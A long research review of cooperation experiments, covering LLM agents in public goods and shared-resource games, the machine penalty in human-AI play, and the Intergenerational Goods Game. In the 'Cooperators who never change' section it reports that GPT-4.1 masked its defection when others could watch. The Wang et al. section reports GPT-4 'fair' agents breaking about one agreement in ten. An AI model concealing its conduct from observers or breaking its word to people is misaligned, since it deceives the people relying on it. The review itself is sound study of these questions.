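These results do not clearly show that selection favoured generous agents. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make any strategy it rewrites a little more generous, donations would rise even if the survivors were picked at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they can't rule this out. For this reason, a later market study, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), includes a condition without selection.

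### Larger groups and selection between them

Reputation and retaliation are hard to use in a large anonymous crowd. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies with either a collective or a selfish attitude. The strategies played three games, including the public goods game with a fund that doubles contributions. Each player saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

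The simulation has 512 users, who play in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compares earnings with another user from the whole population and may copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying is 50 percent when the two earned the same, and it rises to only 73 percent when the other user earned more by the largest possible amount. The table shows the averages after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare ranges from 0 percent, the lowest total a group could earn, to 100 percent, the highest.

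| Game | Groups of 4: collective agents | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective agents | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Shared disaster risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. When half of the population is collective, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of collective agents, and other agents may copy these successful members. A group of 64 will almost never consist entirely of collective agents.

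That explanation seems incomplete for the public goods game. A contributor gives up 1 point and gets back 0.5 in a group of four, or about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups therefore reduce the advantage of defecting, but they don't reverse it. If some agents always contributed and the rest never did, the defectors would still earn 0.5 more on average in random groups of four, regardless of how many there were of each. The collective strategies probably also lasted because many of them are conditional. Those written by Claude and GPT typically keep cooperating if at least one of the three others cooperated, while Gemini's do so only if all three did.

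The attitude labels again predict behaviour poorly. In the shared resource game with groups of four, 41 percent of the final population were Gemini agents given the selfish prompt, yet the groups achieved 91 percent of the possible welfare.

The abstract of the study's first version, from February 2026, reported that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. The revised abstract drops this claim, so the claim shouldn't count against the more favourable results for newer models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

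*Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) sets out the standard theory of group selection, in which selection favours selfishness within groups while competition between groups favours those whose members cooperate. But if groups also play a prisoner's dilemma against one another, selection works against cooperation at both levels unless the population has some spatial structure, according to *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026). This matters for companies because a firm whose agents cooperate perfectly with one another could still profit from overfishing a lake it shares with other firms.

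### Cooperators who never change

A designer could also exempt some cooperators from selection and hope that others follow their example. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) placed anchoring agents, whose behaviour was fixed to be altruistic, among language models in a public goods game. The models around them cooperated more, but most reverted to self-interest in new environments. GPT-4.1 also masked its defection when others could see its actions. The researchers conclude that the models complied strategically without adopting a norm.

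The reversion is good evidence that the benefit depends on the anchors being present. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because an inequity-averse player also stops cooperating when it no longer expects others to. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to move the models to a new game without changing what they expect of their partners. GPT-4.1's behaviour under scrutiny is harder to reconcile with an internalised norm.

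Fixed cooperators also need someone to fund them. In a public goods game, they earn less than the free riders in their group, so a user who cares about earnings would replace them. A public body might fund them, as it does other public goods, but it would have to keep funding them.

### Rules and exclusion

A rule that binds everyone can make cooperation in each agent's own interest, even without altruism. In the four-player fund, an agent gains 0.5 by keeping its point, so a fine slightly above 0.5 deters an egoist that calculates its payoff. If agents instead copy the highest earner in their group, cooperation spreads only if the fine exceeds 1, because an unfined defector earns 1 point more than the cooperators in its group.

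*CoopEval* (2026) tests language models under mechanisms that can make cooperating the best choice even for selfish agents. The models' most common reasons for cooperating were their own payoffs and the strategic equilibrium. Such mechanisms can therefore work without social preferences, though someone has to enforce them.

The agents might do the enforcing themselves. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) studies a simulated economy in which AI agents grow barley or hops and must trade with each other to make beer. Each agent sends some of its beer to humans and uses the rest to take over more farms. A written constitution guides its choices, and trading partners can read it.

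Agents that simply share with humans soon disappear. If they send away half their beer, they have half as much to invest as selfish agents, who keep everything and can trade with everyone. Agents that refuse to trade with those who don't share last longer. Suppose a fraction p of the population are such enforcers. An enforcer finds an acceptable partner with probability p and reinvests half of the beer, so it invests p/2 on average. A selfish agent can trade only with other selfish agents and reinvests everything, so it invests 1 − p. Enforcers grow faster if

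p/2 > 1 − p

which means that they need more than two thirds of the population. In Chassang's simulations with a language model, the enforcers eventually collapsed too. The strictest kind, which also checks whether its partners are equally strict, lasted longer but then declined more steeply.

Humans received the most beer for the longest time when agents followed a constitution that told them to share, and to exclude others, only when its followers formed a large enough majority. These agents don't ruin themselves while they are outnumbered, but they give humans little during that period. The method also depends on agents being able to read one another's real constitutions, because a selfish agent with a convincing fake could keep trading.

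The humans in this economy are in a worse position than the cooperators in the four-player fund, where a cooperative group earns more than a selfish one. The humans give nothing back to the agents, so a group of agents that shares with them grows more slowly than one that doesn't. Competition between groups therefore works against sharing too. The same would be true of agents that leave resources for people not yet born.

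## Fair artificial agents playing with people

People often cooperate less when they know their partner is a machine, a drop called the machine penalty. In the one-shot experiments in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, people seem to have a lower β towards machines.

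The penalty is hard to measure because a machine has no use for money. According to *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, more than 160 studies differ drastically in how they set the machine's payoffs and in what they tell participants about them. If nobody receives the machine's points, an altruist has no reason to cooperate with it.

### Early experiments with repeated games

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall et al., 2018) compared 25 algorithms in repeated games. According to Hauser, only a few did well across a range of tasks. One cooperated especially well with other algorithms but not much with people, who also mostly failed to cooperate with one another. Both human-algorithm and human-human pairs cooperated substantially more once the players could use cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs.

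In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that people cooperated less when they knew their partner was a machine, which lowered long-term payoffs. A designer might therefore have to choose between being honest that an agent is a machine and getting more cooperation from people.

Later research has looked for ways to avoid this choice. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues had nearly 2,000 people play a repeated public goods game. Allowing only rewards or only punishments increased cooperation with supposed machines, but the penalty disappeared only when players could both reward and punish one another.

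### Three personas

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tried changing the machine's character instead. Their 1,152 participants, all students in China, played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Players got 70 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator 10. Before choosing, each player sent two messages to the other. Half of the participants knew whether they were playing with people or "intelligent machines", and the other half knew only that their partners could be either.

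The machines all ran on GPT-4 with different personas in their prompts. The prompts described the selfish agent as caring only about its own payoff and the cooperative agent as wanting both players to do well. They described the fair agent as aiming to maximise its own payoff while valuing fairness and giving some weight to its partner's payoff and feelings. No prompt specified whether an agent should cooperate or keep its promises.

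The table shows the results for participants who knew what their partners were. I calculated the "agreed and cooperated" column from the two columns before it.

| Partner | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements people broke | Rounds in which a person agreed and cooperated | Agreements the agent broke | People's cooperation, compared with human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 75.5% | 45.2% | 41% | – | – |
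| Fair agent | 87.5% | 56.8% | 38% | 9.6% | −3.8 points |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 68.2% | 26% | 0% | −16.9 points |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 79.2% | 17% | 71.7% | −26.5 points |

Only the fair agents had no statistically significant penalty. People still broke their word to these agents more often than to other people, but they also made more agreements with them, which almost made up the difference.

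The agents were "imperfectly fair" because they broke about one agreement in ten. Experts who read the agents' reasoning attributed these broken agreements mainly to aversion to risk or inequality, not to a wish to exploit the partner. The caution was reasonable because people broke more than half of their agreements with fair agents.

### Why the cooperative agents did worse

The result for the cooperative agents is surprising if people apply inequity aversion to machines. Defecting against an agent that is certain to cooperate is worth 80 − 70β, and cooperating is worth 70, so anyone with a β above 1/7 should cooperate. Most estimates of the average person's β are higher. An agent that sometimes defects should be harder to cooperate with, because the person risks getting 10 while the agent gets 80.

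Participants rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy and fairer than the fair ones, but less intelligent. In games with machines, perceived intelligence predicted cooperation, but perceived trustworthiness did not. The best predictor was a person's guess of how many other participants had cooperated. People who played with fair agents gave the highest guesses, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these agents had established a norm of cooperation. But participants guessed after all ten rounds, so those who had cooperated may have assumed that others did too.

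Wang and colleagues also fitted a curve in which people cooperate more as agents start to break promises, then less as broken promises become common. The cooperative agents never broke an agreement, so the rising part of the curve is largely a comparison between two personas that also differ in other ways. This is not good evidence that a designer should make an otherwise kind agent break promises occasionally.

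A more serious problem is that the researchers ran the treatments in different cities. When participants knew what their partners were, those playing with fair agents were in Xi'an, and everyone else was in Kunming. One of the two Xi'an sessions also had an average age of 25, compared with 20 to 22 in Kunming. This doesn't undermine the penalty for cooperative agents, but differences between the participants may partly explain the fair agents' advantage. When participants did not know what their partners were, the gap between fair and cooperative agents shrank from 13 points to 4 and was not statistically significant in the paper's comparison of averages.

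### When the machine can answer back

Wang and colleagues' participants never met the same partner twice, so an exploited agent could not retaliate. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, 234 people played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. After each round, the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing. If both players cooperated, each got 30 points, and if both defected, each got 17. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, always cooperating earns 150 points on average and always defecting earns 105, so even a selfish player has a good reason to cooperate.

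People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 percent of rounds without communication, 84 percent when they could chat before each game, and 85 percent when they could chat before every round. With chat before every round, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 about 8 percentage points more often than with each other. This difference was borderline significant, and in the last three games it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

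There was no machine penalty when players could talk. The experiment cannot show that talking removed one, because no human pairs played in silence. Anwar and Georgalos also cite several 2025 studies in which people cooperated less when they knew they were playing with an AI.

GPT-5.2 nearly always started by cooperating and rarely defected first, but it punished defection for longer than people did. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. Like Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents, GPT-5.2 tended to cooperate, but it could reduce what people gained by exploiting it.

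### Fair agents in a population that learns

*Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) models how people adapt to a few fair machines in the ultimatum game. Each simulated person has an offer p and a minimum acceptable offer q, and copies people who earn more. Without machines, and without information about what others will accept, both p and q fall to zero.

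The artificial agents try to raise both numbers. They estimate each person's q and offer exactly that, so people who demand more get more. When a person makes them an offer, they accept it with probability

f(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ(0.25 − p)))

where θ (theta) sets how sharply acceptance rises around an offer of 25 percent. In the main simulations, the agents account for a tenth of each person's interactions. The population can end up in one of three states:

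- **People become fairer to everyone.** Suppose people offer exactly what others demand. A slightly higher offer gives money away in the nine interactions out of ten that are with people, who would have accepted anyway. It pays only if agents become much more likely to accept, which by my calculation requires a θ above about 50. At θ = 100, offers settle at about 27 percent. "Successful nudging" here means reaching the agents' standard, not an equal split.
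- **Nothing changes.** If people offer almost nothing, the agents will reject a slightly better offer too, so nobody gains by becoming a little more generous.
- **People deal fairly only with machines.** If people demand more than they offer, they reject one another's offers, and a slightly higher offer still fails. Only the agents' responses then affect what people learn. Demands rise to half, because the agents meet them, while offers settle at about 29 percent for θ = 100. The agents accept most of these offers, but other people reject them all.

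The agents cause the third outcome by rewarding people for demanding more, whether or not people also offer more. Cimpeanu and Stewart found that this outcome disappears if the agents' acceptance point is 50 percent instead of 25, presumably because offers then rise far enough to meet demands.

These results assume that people don't know which partners are machines. When Cimpeanu and Stewart allow agents to reveal that they are machines, the best policy is either always to do so or never to. Always revealing is better if people respond by both offering and demanding more. Otherwise, the best policy depends on how well the agent can guess people's demands and whether revealing itself improves those guesses.

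### Strict responders and generous proposers

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models the two roles separately, with 100 people who only make offers and another 100 who only respond. Each offer is either 50 or 10 percent, and each responder either accepts both offers or accepts only 50 percent.

AI proposers that always offer half do little to encourage fairness, because a responder who accepts anything gets the same half as one who insists on it. AI responders that reject 10 percent are more effective because they make low offers less profitable. Song and colleagues also tested AI proposers that offer half only to responders who insist on it, which gives people a reason to insist.

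According to the paper, about 58 strict AI responders or eight discriminating AI proposers are needed when people almost always copy higher earners. These numbers look too low to me. If all 100 human responders accept low offers and there are 58 strict AI responders, a low offer earns 0.9 · 100/158 = 0.57 on average, while a fair one earns 0.5. Fair offers earn more only with more than 80 strict responders. By the same reasoning, insisting on half earns more only with more than 25 discriminating proposers.

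The threshold of 58 may be a computing artefact. By the paper's formulas, the chance that a single fair proposer's strategy takes over is about 10⁻²⁹⁹ with 58 strict responders and 10⁻³¹⁵ with 57. Standard computer arithmetic fails below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, which lies between these two values. The payoffs alone imply the ranking of the three kinds of agent, so an artefact would not change it.

People who are fair only to machines almost never appear in this model, although its discriminating proposers also reward people for demanding more. The result probably differs from that of the 2023 analysis because proposers here can change their offers in larger steps. A proposer who faces strict responders can jump from offering 10 percent to offering 50 and succeed immediately. In the 2023 analysis, people change their offers a little at a time and gain nothing from other people until they have closed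 the whole gap.

### Letting an agent play for you

An artificial agent can also play in a person's place. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) used the game of shared disaster risk that Huynh and colleagues later gave to language models. Players had a 90 percent chance of losing everything if their group missed its target.

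Some participants chose one of five simple agents to play all ten rounds for them. Three paid a fixed 0, 2 or 4 units each round. A "compensator" paid only when the others' payments in the previous round totalled 10 units or less, and a "reciprocal" agent paid only when they totalled at least 10. Other participants set an agent's first payment and its responses themselves. Nobody could change an agent once the game had started.

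| Players | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 |
| Six chosen agents | 13 of 15 |
| Six agents that participants had programmed | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 |

The mixed groups did about as well as all-human groups, even though their agents came from successful groups in the programming treatment. With so few groups, even the apparent benefit of delegation could be due to chance. The figures for all-human groups also come from a separate experiment.

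Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation helps because people have to think through the whole game in advance and fear betrayal less when they act through an agent. A fixed plan also prevents someone from giving up halfway through. None of this requires the agents to have a social preference, since at this level of risk even an egoist should contribute a fair share if the others will.

Most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. In the mixed groups that failed, 80 percent of people thought the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. People can blame machines for a failure even when they do not know which players are machines.

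### Above human levels?

Hauser observed in 2025 that no existing study had shown a substantial rise in overall cooperation from adding AI players. At best, mixed groups had cooperated only as much as all-human groups. Wang and colleagues' fair agents and the mixed groups in the delegation experiment fit this pattern. GPT-5.2's 8-point advantage is the best evidence against the pattern so far, but the advantage was small and faded as people gained experience.

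Whether cooperative agents increase cooperation also depends on whose choices are counted. Wang and colleagues counted only the people's choices. Their figures imply that human pairs cooperated at most 66 percent of the time. The cooperative agents almost always cooperated, so human-agent pairs cooperated more overall than human pairs did, even though the people in them cooperated less.

People also earned more with these agents. Someone whose partner always cooperates gets 70 or 80 points per round, while two people playing each other can average at most 70. If the agent's points are worth nothing to anyone, exploiting it harms no one. But if the agent plays for another person, that person gets 10 points each time someone exploits it, and would do better with a fair agent that sometimes refuses to cooperate.

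## People deciding for later generations: the Intergenerational Goods Game

A person who exploits a machine or another player can see who loses, but in an intergenerational dilemma the people who lose arrive later and cannot respond. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) designed the Intergenerational Goods Game in *Cooperating with the future* to find out how people treat later generations.

Five players form a generation and share a pool of 100 units. Each player takes between 0 and 20 units without seeing what the others take. If the five take 50 units or less in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next generation. If they take more, the pool is gone and every later generation gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80 percent chance that another follows, so a game lasts five generations on average.

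A fair share is 10 units, and Hauser and colleagues count anyone who takes 10 or less as a cooperator. A game yields 250 units on average if every generation takes 50, but only 100 if the first generation takes everything.

Players' earnings depend only on how much they take and on whether earlier generations left them a full pool. An egoist therefore takes 20 units whatever the others do, and five egoists earn twice as much as five cooperators.

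### A cooperative majority that empties the pool

Hauser and colleagues recruited Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A player could earn up to $1 from the game and gave up 50 cents by taking a fair share instead of the maximum. In 20 games without further rules, 68 percent of players cooperated. Yet only 4 of the 18 games that continued to a second generation still had a pool. Two pools reached the third generation and none reached the fourth.

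One player who takes 20 units can ruin a pool that the other four are trying to save. If 68 percent of players cooperate, players decide independently, and every cooperator takes exactly 10 units, all five cooperate in only 14.5 percent of groups (0.68^5). In the experiment, slightly more first generations saved the pool, 4 of 20, because some players took less than their share.

*The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) found much the same with higher stakes. Groups of three German students received €10 each, and the next group would receive money only if they paid at least €15 between them. A fair share was now €5, but again 68 percent of players paid at least that much. The second group received money in 29 percent of the 17 sessions, and the fourth group never did.

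### Why a binding vote works

Hauser and colleagues then ran 20 games with a median vote. Each of the five players proposed an amount to take, and everyone had to take the middle amount. Every generation in all 20 games sustained the pool.

In an ordinary public goods game, even egoists would vote for full cooperation, because the vote binds everyone and each player gains. In the Intergenerational Goods Game, an egoist would vote to take 20 units, so voting can preserve the resource for later generations only if most voters care about something besides their own payoff.

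Hauser and colleagues give two reasons why voting succeeds. First, three cooperators can overrule two defectors. If 68 percent of players are cooperators, at least three of the five cooperate in 81 percent of groups. Second, more people cooperate when they vote. The share of cooperators rose to 88 percent, which raises the chance of a cooperative majority to nearly 99 percent.

The change in people's choices matters more as generations pass. If a pool has an 81 percent chance of surviving each generation, only about 4 percent of pools last 15 generations. With 88 percent cooperators, about 81 percent of pools last that long.

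Hauser and colleagues attribute this change to conditional cooperators, people who will cooperate if enough others do. Without a vote, a cooperator gives up 10 units for certain but may save nothing. If 68 percent of people cooperate, each taking exactly 10 units, the chance that all four other group members cooperate is only 21 percent. Under the vote, nobody gives up 10 units unless the majority does too, and then the pool survives.

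People also give up less by showing restraint under a vote. A single vote decides whether the pool survives only when the other four voters split evenly, which happens in about 7 percent of groups if 88 percent of people vote to take 10 or less. Voting for 10 units instead of 20 therefore means giving up about 0.7 units on average. Someone who cares only slightly about later players, or who mainly wants to feel decent, might vote for restraint even if they would not give up 10 units for certain.

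### Why a partly binding vote fails

In another 20 games, the median vote bound only three of the five players. The other two chose how much to take without learning the result of the vote. If the three voters take 10 units each, they leave 20 for the other two, so if either of them takes the maximum, the pool is ruined unless the other takes nothing. The voters also have less reason to hold back if they expect the pool to be ruined.

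The partial vote preserved the pool in 70 percent of first generations, compared with 20 percent without a vote. To estimate longer-run survival, Hauser and colleagues simulated thousands of games by recombining the participants' actual decisions. In these simulations, only 1.5 percent of pools remained after 15 generations under the partial vote, compared with 84 percent under the full vote. These figures correspond to survival rates of roughly 75 and 99 percent per generation. A 75 percent success rate would be a great improvement in most social dilemmas, but it is too low here because the pool has to survive every generation.

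Hauser and colleagues also tested the full vote in versions of the game that made restraint harder. They lowered either the chance of another generation or the amount a generation could safely take, and between 71 and 94 percent of pools still survived, depending on the version.

Hauser and colleagues compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that did not bind every country. They also found that more democratic countries score higher on an index of energy sustainability, after allowing for income and several other differences. This only weakly supports the voting result, because it is a correlation and the index also rewards secure and affordable energy. A national vote cannot bind other countries, so a world of democracies may resemble the partial vote more than the full one.

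### When nobody knows the limit

Players in the original game know exactly how much they can take, but nobody knows how much fishing or warming a natural system can withstand. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) set the limit at 40 units, or 8 per player. They told some groups the exact figure and others only that it lay between 30 and 50.

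The table shows how often groups that inherited a full pool passed one on. Each condition had only ten games, so the researchers also regrouped the participants at random in simulations. One simulation counted the choices of people who had not voted as if they were votes.

| | Limit known | Limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Real groups, no vote | 16.7% | 23.1% |
| Real groups, binding vote | 87.5% | 84.6% |
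| Simulated, no vote | 19.1% | 8.1% |
| Simulated, non-voters' choices counted as votes | 32.8% | 55.8% |
| Simulated, binding vote | 90.3% | 78.3% |

When people knew the limit, overruling extreme players added about 14 percentage points, and the change in people's choices added another 57. When the limit was uncertain, overruling extreme players accounted for most of the increase. The choices of people who did not vote varied more under uncertainty, with some taking 6 units or less and others taking 10, so the middle choice was often safe even though the total was not.

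These results may make voting under uncertainty look safer than it is, because the true limit was always 40, in the middle of the range. To be sure of saving the pool, a group had to take no more than 30. If the true limit had been 30, many of the groups that succeeded might have failed.

Balmford and colleagues also asked players to predict what the others in their group would choose. Without a vote, players took about 0.7 units more for each extra unit they expected the others to take on average. With a vote, the best predictor of a player's proposal was the middle proposal they expected. Players seem to have understood whose choice mattered and to have matched it.

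The predictions do not prove that distrust causes people to take more. Someone who has decided to take 20 units may believe that others will do the same because it is comforting, and the players earned nothing for accurate predictions.

Voting also seems to reduce how much people take by more than their expectations of others can explain. Balmford and colleagues report that players with the same beliefs took 3.06 fewer units when they voted. In their equation, however, this figure applies to players who expect the others to take nothing. The difference is about 1.7 units for players who expect everyone else to take 10.

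### Punishing people who take from the future

A binding vote needs someone to enforce it, which is difficult between countries. Lohse and Waichman therefore let the members of a generation punish one another after seeing what each had paid. A player could pay €1 to take €3 away from another member of the group, up to twice per person.

The second generation received money in 56 percent of sessions with punishment, compared with 29 percent without it. The fourth generation received money in 17 percent of sessions with punishment and in none without it. The share of players who paid at least a fair share rose only from 68 to 79 percent, which was not statistically significant. But a small change in individual behaviour can have a large effect when a group needs nearly everyone to cooperate. If three players each cooperate with a probability of 68 percent, all three cooperate 31 percent of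 the time. At 79 percent, all three cooperate 49 percent of the time.

Punishment did not significantly raise average earnings, because the fines used up much of what the extra cooperation produced. Players could punish only after the payments, which was too late to help the next generation, so the pool survived only if the threat of punishment worked in advance.

More than 90 percent of those who punished gave a reason involving fairness to later groups. A pure altruist would not have punished, since a fine helps nobody once the decision is final. People may therefore care how their contemporaries treat later players, not only what later players end up with.

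### Deciding alone

In all of these games, a player who takes too much may not care about later generations, or may expect the other players in their own generation to ruin the pool anyway. In *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by removing those other players.

Their pool held 60 units and refilled if a generation took 30 or less. In one version, one person decided for each generation and could take up to 60 units. In the other, three people decided at the same time and could take up to 20 each. The 260 participants, visitors to science events in Montpellier, said how much they would take in the first generation, in a middle generation and in the fifth and last. The researchers then assigned them to generations at random. The table shows how many took no more than half of what they could.

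| Generation | Deciding alone | Deciding among three |
|---|---|---|
| First | 97.8% | 69.9% |
| Middle | 96.4% | 76.4% |
| Last | 65% | 63% |

Bayle and colleagues put the probability that all three members of a first generation cooperate at 0.397. The calculation in their appendix uses cooperation rates of 73.5 and 79.5 percent, but the reported rates are 69.9 and 76.4 percent. With the reported rates, the probability is about 0.34 (0.699 cubed), and an average of 1.6 of the five generations would have access to the pool, not 1.75.

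The error has little effect on the conclusion, because neither figure accounts for players who take less than their share and so offset someone else's taking too much. When the researchers recombined people's actual choices, 52 percent of first generations with three members preserved the pool, and an average of 2.2 generations had access to it. With one person deciding, the figures were 98 percent and 4.7 generations.

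### Altruism multiplied by trust

Bayle and colleagues explain the difference with a model of one player in a group of three. The player expects the other two to take an amount that leaves z units before the group reaches its limit of 30. The weight β is how much the player values the next generation's welfare relative to that of the player's own generation, and is unrelated to Fehr and Schmidt's weight on being ahead. The player believes that the pool will survive with probability p if the player takes only z.

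The player assumes that each later generation will take exactly 30 units, and applies the same weight and the same doubt at every step. The future is then worth

30βp + 30(βp)² + 30(βp)³ + ... = 30βp/(1 − βp)

A player who holds back gets z units now and this future value. A player who takes the maximum gets 20 units, and the pool is gone. Holding back is better if

z + 30βp/(1 − βp) ≥ 20

Subtracting z from both sides and multiplying by 1 − βp gives 30βp ≥ (20 − z)(1 − βp). Collecting the terms in βp then gives the condition:

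βp ≥ (20 − z)/(50 − z)

If the other two take their fair shares, z is 10 and βp must be at least 0.25. If they take 25 units between them, z is 5 and the threshold rises to 0.33. If they take the whole 30, z is 0 and the threshold rises to 0.4. Because altruism (β) is multiplied by trust (p), even a very altruistic player will take the maximum if p is close to zero.

A small amount of distrust can be enough to make a player take 20 units. Suppose β is 0.5 and p equals z/10, one of the rules for beliefs that Bayle and colleagues consider. If the player expects the others to take 20 units in total, p is 1 and βp is 0.5, well above the threshold of 0.25. If the player expects them to take 24 in total, or 2 units too many each, z is 6 and βp falls to 0.3, while the threshold rises to 14/44, or about 0.32. The player then takes 20 units because βp is below the threshold.

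A person who decides alone has no such doubts but must be more altruistic to hold back. Holding back is worth 30/(1 − β) and taking everything is worth 60, so β must be at least 0.5. The threshold is higher because the lone decider gives up 30 units to leave 30 for the next generation, while a player in a group of three gives up 10. Similarly, holding back cost €4.50 in both versions of the experiment, but a group that preserved the pool left the next generation three times as much money as a lone decider did.

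In the model, the 97.8 percent who held back when deciding alone must all have a β of at least 0.5. If people in the groups of three had trusted one another, almost all of them should then have held back too, so in the model only distrust can explain why 30 percent did not.

The last generation's choices cast doubt on this reasoning. Nobody comes after it, so the model predicts that everyone will take the maximum, yet nearly two thirds took less. Some of the restraint in earlier generations was therefore probably unrelated to later players. Similarly, most of the language models in the game of shared disaster risk paid even when there was no risk. In addition, 62 percent of first-generation lone deciders took less than the 30 units they could safely take. Taking less than 30 is a dominated action that helps nobody, because the pool refills completely either way.

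Bayle and colleagues suggest that some participants may have valued preserving the resource for its own sake, misunderstood the game or not cared about the money. Some were reluctant to accept any payment. The gap between the two versions remained when the researchers left out children aged 14 or under, and when they left out everyone who made a mistake on the comprehension questions.

Comparing earlier generations with the last one, which has no successors, is also a better way to measure the effect of contemporaries. Having successors raised restraint by more than 30 percentage points among people who decided alone, but by only 7 to 13 points in groups of three. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of strong altruism than the 97.8 percent alone would be, but still good evidence that deciding with contemporaries weakens whatever altruism there is.

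The comparison between people deciding alone and people in groups of three was not fully randomized, because half of the people in the groups came from a final session in which nobody decided alone. The 28-point gap is probably too large for this to explain, but the true effect could be somewhat smaller or larger.

### Indifference or distrust

Indifference to the future cannot explain most of these results. About two thirds of players make their fair share of the sacrifice even when others can easily undo its benefit, and more do so under a binding vote. In *Taking the well-being of future generations seriously* (2013), people also contributed more to a public good when the proceeds went to a future group than when the contributors shared them immediately, whereas people indifferent to the future would have contributed less.

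The binding vote gives a rough idea of how common indifference is. In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, 32 percent of players took more than a fair share when there was no vote, and 12 percent voted to do so when there was. If the 12 percent are the indifferent players, the other 20 percent would cooperate under the right conditions. The true share of indifferent people could be higher, since voting for restraint requires so little sacrifice.

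Some evidence from outside this game also suggests that people trust each other too little. In an American study that Hauser describes in his 2025 review, Andre and colleagues gave people $450 that they could keep or donate to a charity that fights climate change. Participants believed that 51 percent of the others were willing to fight climate change, but the true figure was 62 percent. Telling them how many people were willing to act, and how many thought that something should be done, increased donations.

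In the Intergenerational Goods Game, though, a player who doubts that all four others will hold back is usually right. Even if better information raised the share of cooperators to 88 percent without a vote, and each cooperator took exactly 10 units, all five players would hold back in only 53 percent of groups. A few indifferent people make everyone else's sacrifice likely to fail, which gives the others a reason to stop. Reassurance alone would therefore not preserve the pool for long, whereas a binding vote also prevents those few people from emptying it.

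Inequity aversion is another possible explanation. A player who takes 10 units while a contemporary takes 20 ends up behind, and someone with a high α may refuse this even if the pool would survive. This problem doesn't arise under a binding vote, where everyone gets the same amount, or when one player decides alone. An experiment could separate envy from distrust by having a computer draw the other players' amounts and paying those amounts to nobody. Players would still be unsure whether the pool would survive, but no one could get ahead of them.

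### When generations overlap

The players in these games don't interact again with the generations they provide for, but parents grow old among people whose education they paid for. Rangel's *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods* distinguishes forward goods, such as schooling and a preserved environment, from backward goods, such as pensions and care for elderly parents. If the young support only old people who invested in them, even a selfish generation has a reason to invest in the next one.

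People do not seem to find such arrangements easily. In *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), cooperation could have sustained itself, but participants did not take advantage of the links between generations. The more recent experiment in Hauser's review also found only limited support for self-interest. In *Cooperation Across Generations*, Pang (2026) registered another test, which varies how altruistic players are and how much those in overlapping generations can communicate.

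Overlap between generations also does less to protect distant ones. A pensioner can benefit from a schoolchild's later earnings but not from the gratitude of someone born 200 years from now. A chain of overlapping generations could still protect the distant future, but only if each generation also punishes its elders for neglecting people neither will meet.

### What the game leaves out

The sharp limit may make trust more important in this game than elsewhere. A group can take 50 units without doing harm, but taking 51 destroys everything. Many kinds of environmental damage are more gradual. If each unit left in the pool gave later people one more unit, holding back would always help them, and a simple altruist could ignore what others were likely to take. But gradual damage would also remove the obvious fair share of 10 units, so people could more easily persuade themselves that taking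 a little extra was harmless. The experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

The pool also never grows beyond 100 units, so later players are never richer than earlier ones. Hauser and colleagues note that real future generations probably will be richer and may have technology that reduces the damage. Some people would see this as a reason to sacrifice less. Real generations can also run up debts for future ones, which players in the game cannot do.

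Almost no time passes in these experiments either. The 80 percent chance of another generation represents the discounting of the future, but it doesn't reproduce a delay of a century. Lohse and Waichman's later generations took part in the same session, which lasted at most 40 minutes, and Bayle and colleagues assigned people to generations only after they had made their decisions. The "future" players were living people, often in the same place as the person deciding and much like them. The results are therefore good evidence of how people treat others who cannot repay them, but only indirect evidence of how they treat people who do not yet exist.

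## People training an algorithm that will decide for later people

Players in the Intergenerational Goods Game affect later players through what they leave in the pool. People can also affect later people by providing the examples an AI agent learns from. A developer can have the agent learn fairness from what people do, instead of fine-tuning it on a chosen utility function. If the agent stays in use, it will apply what it learned to people who had no part in training it.

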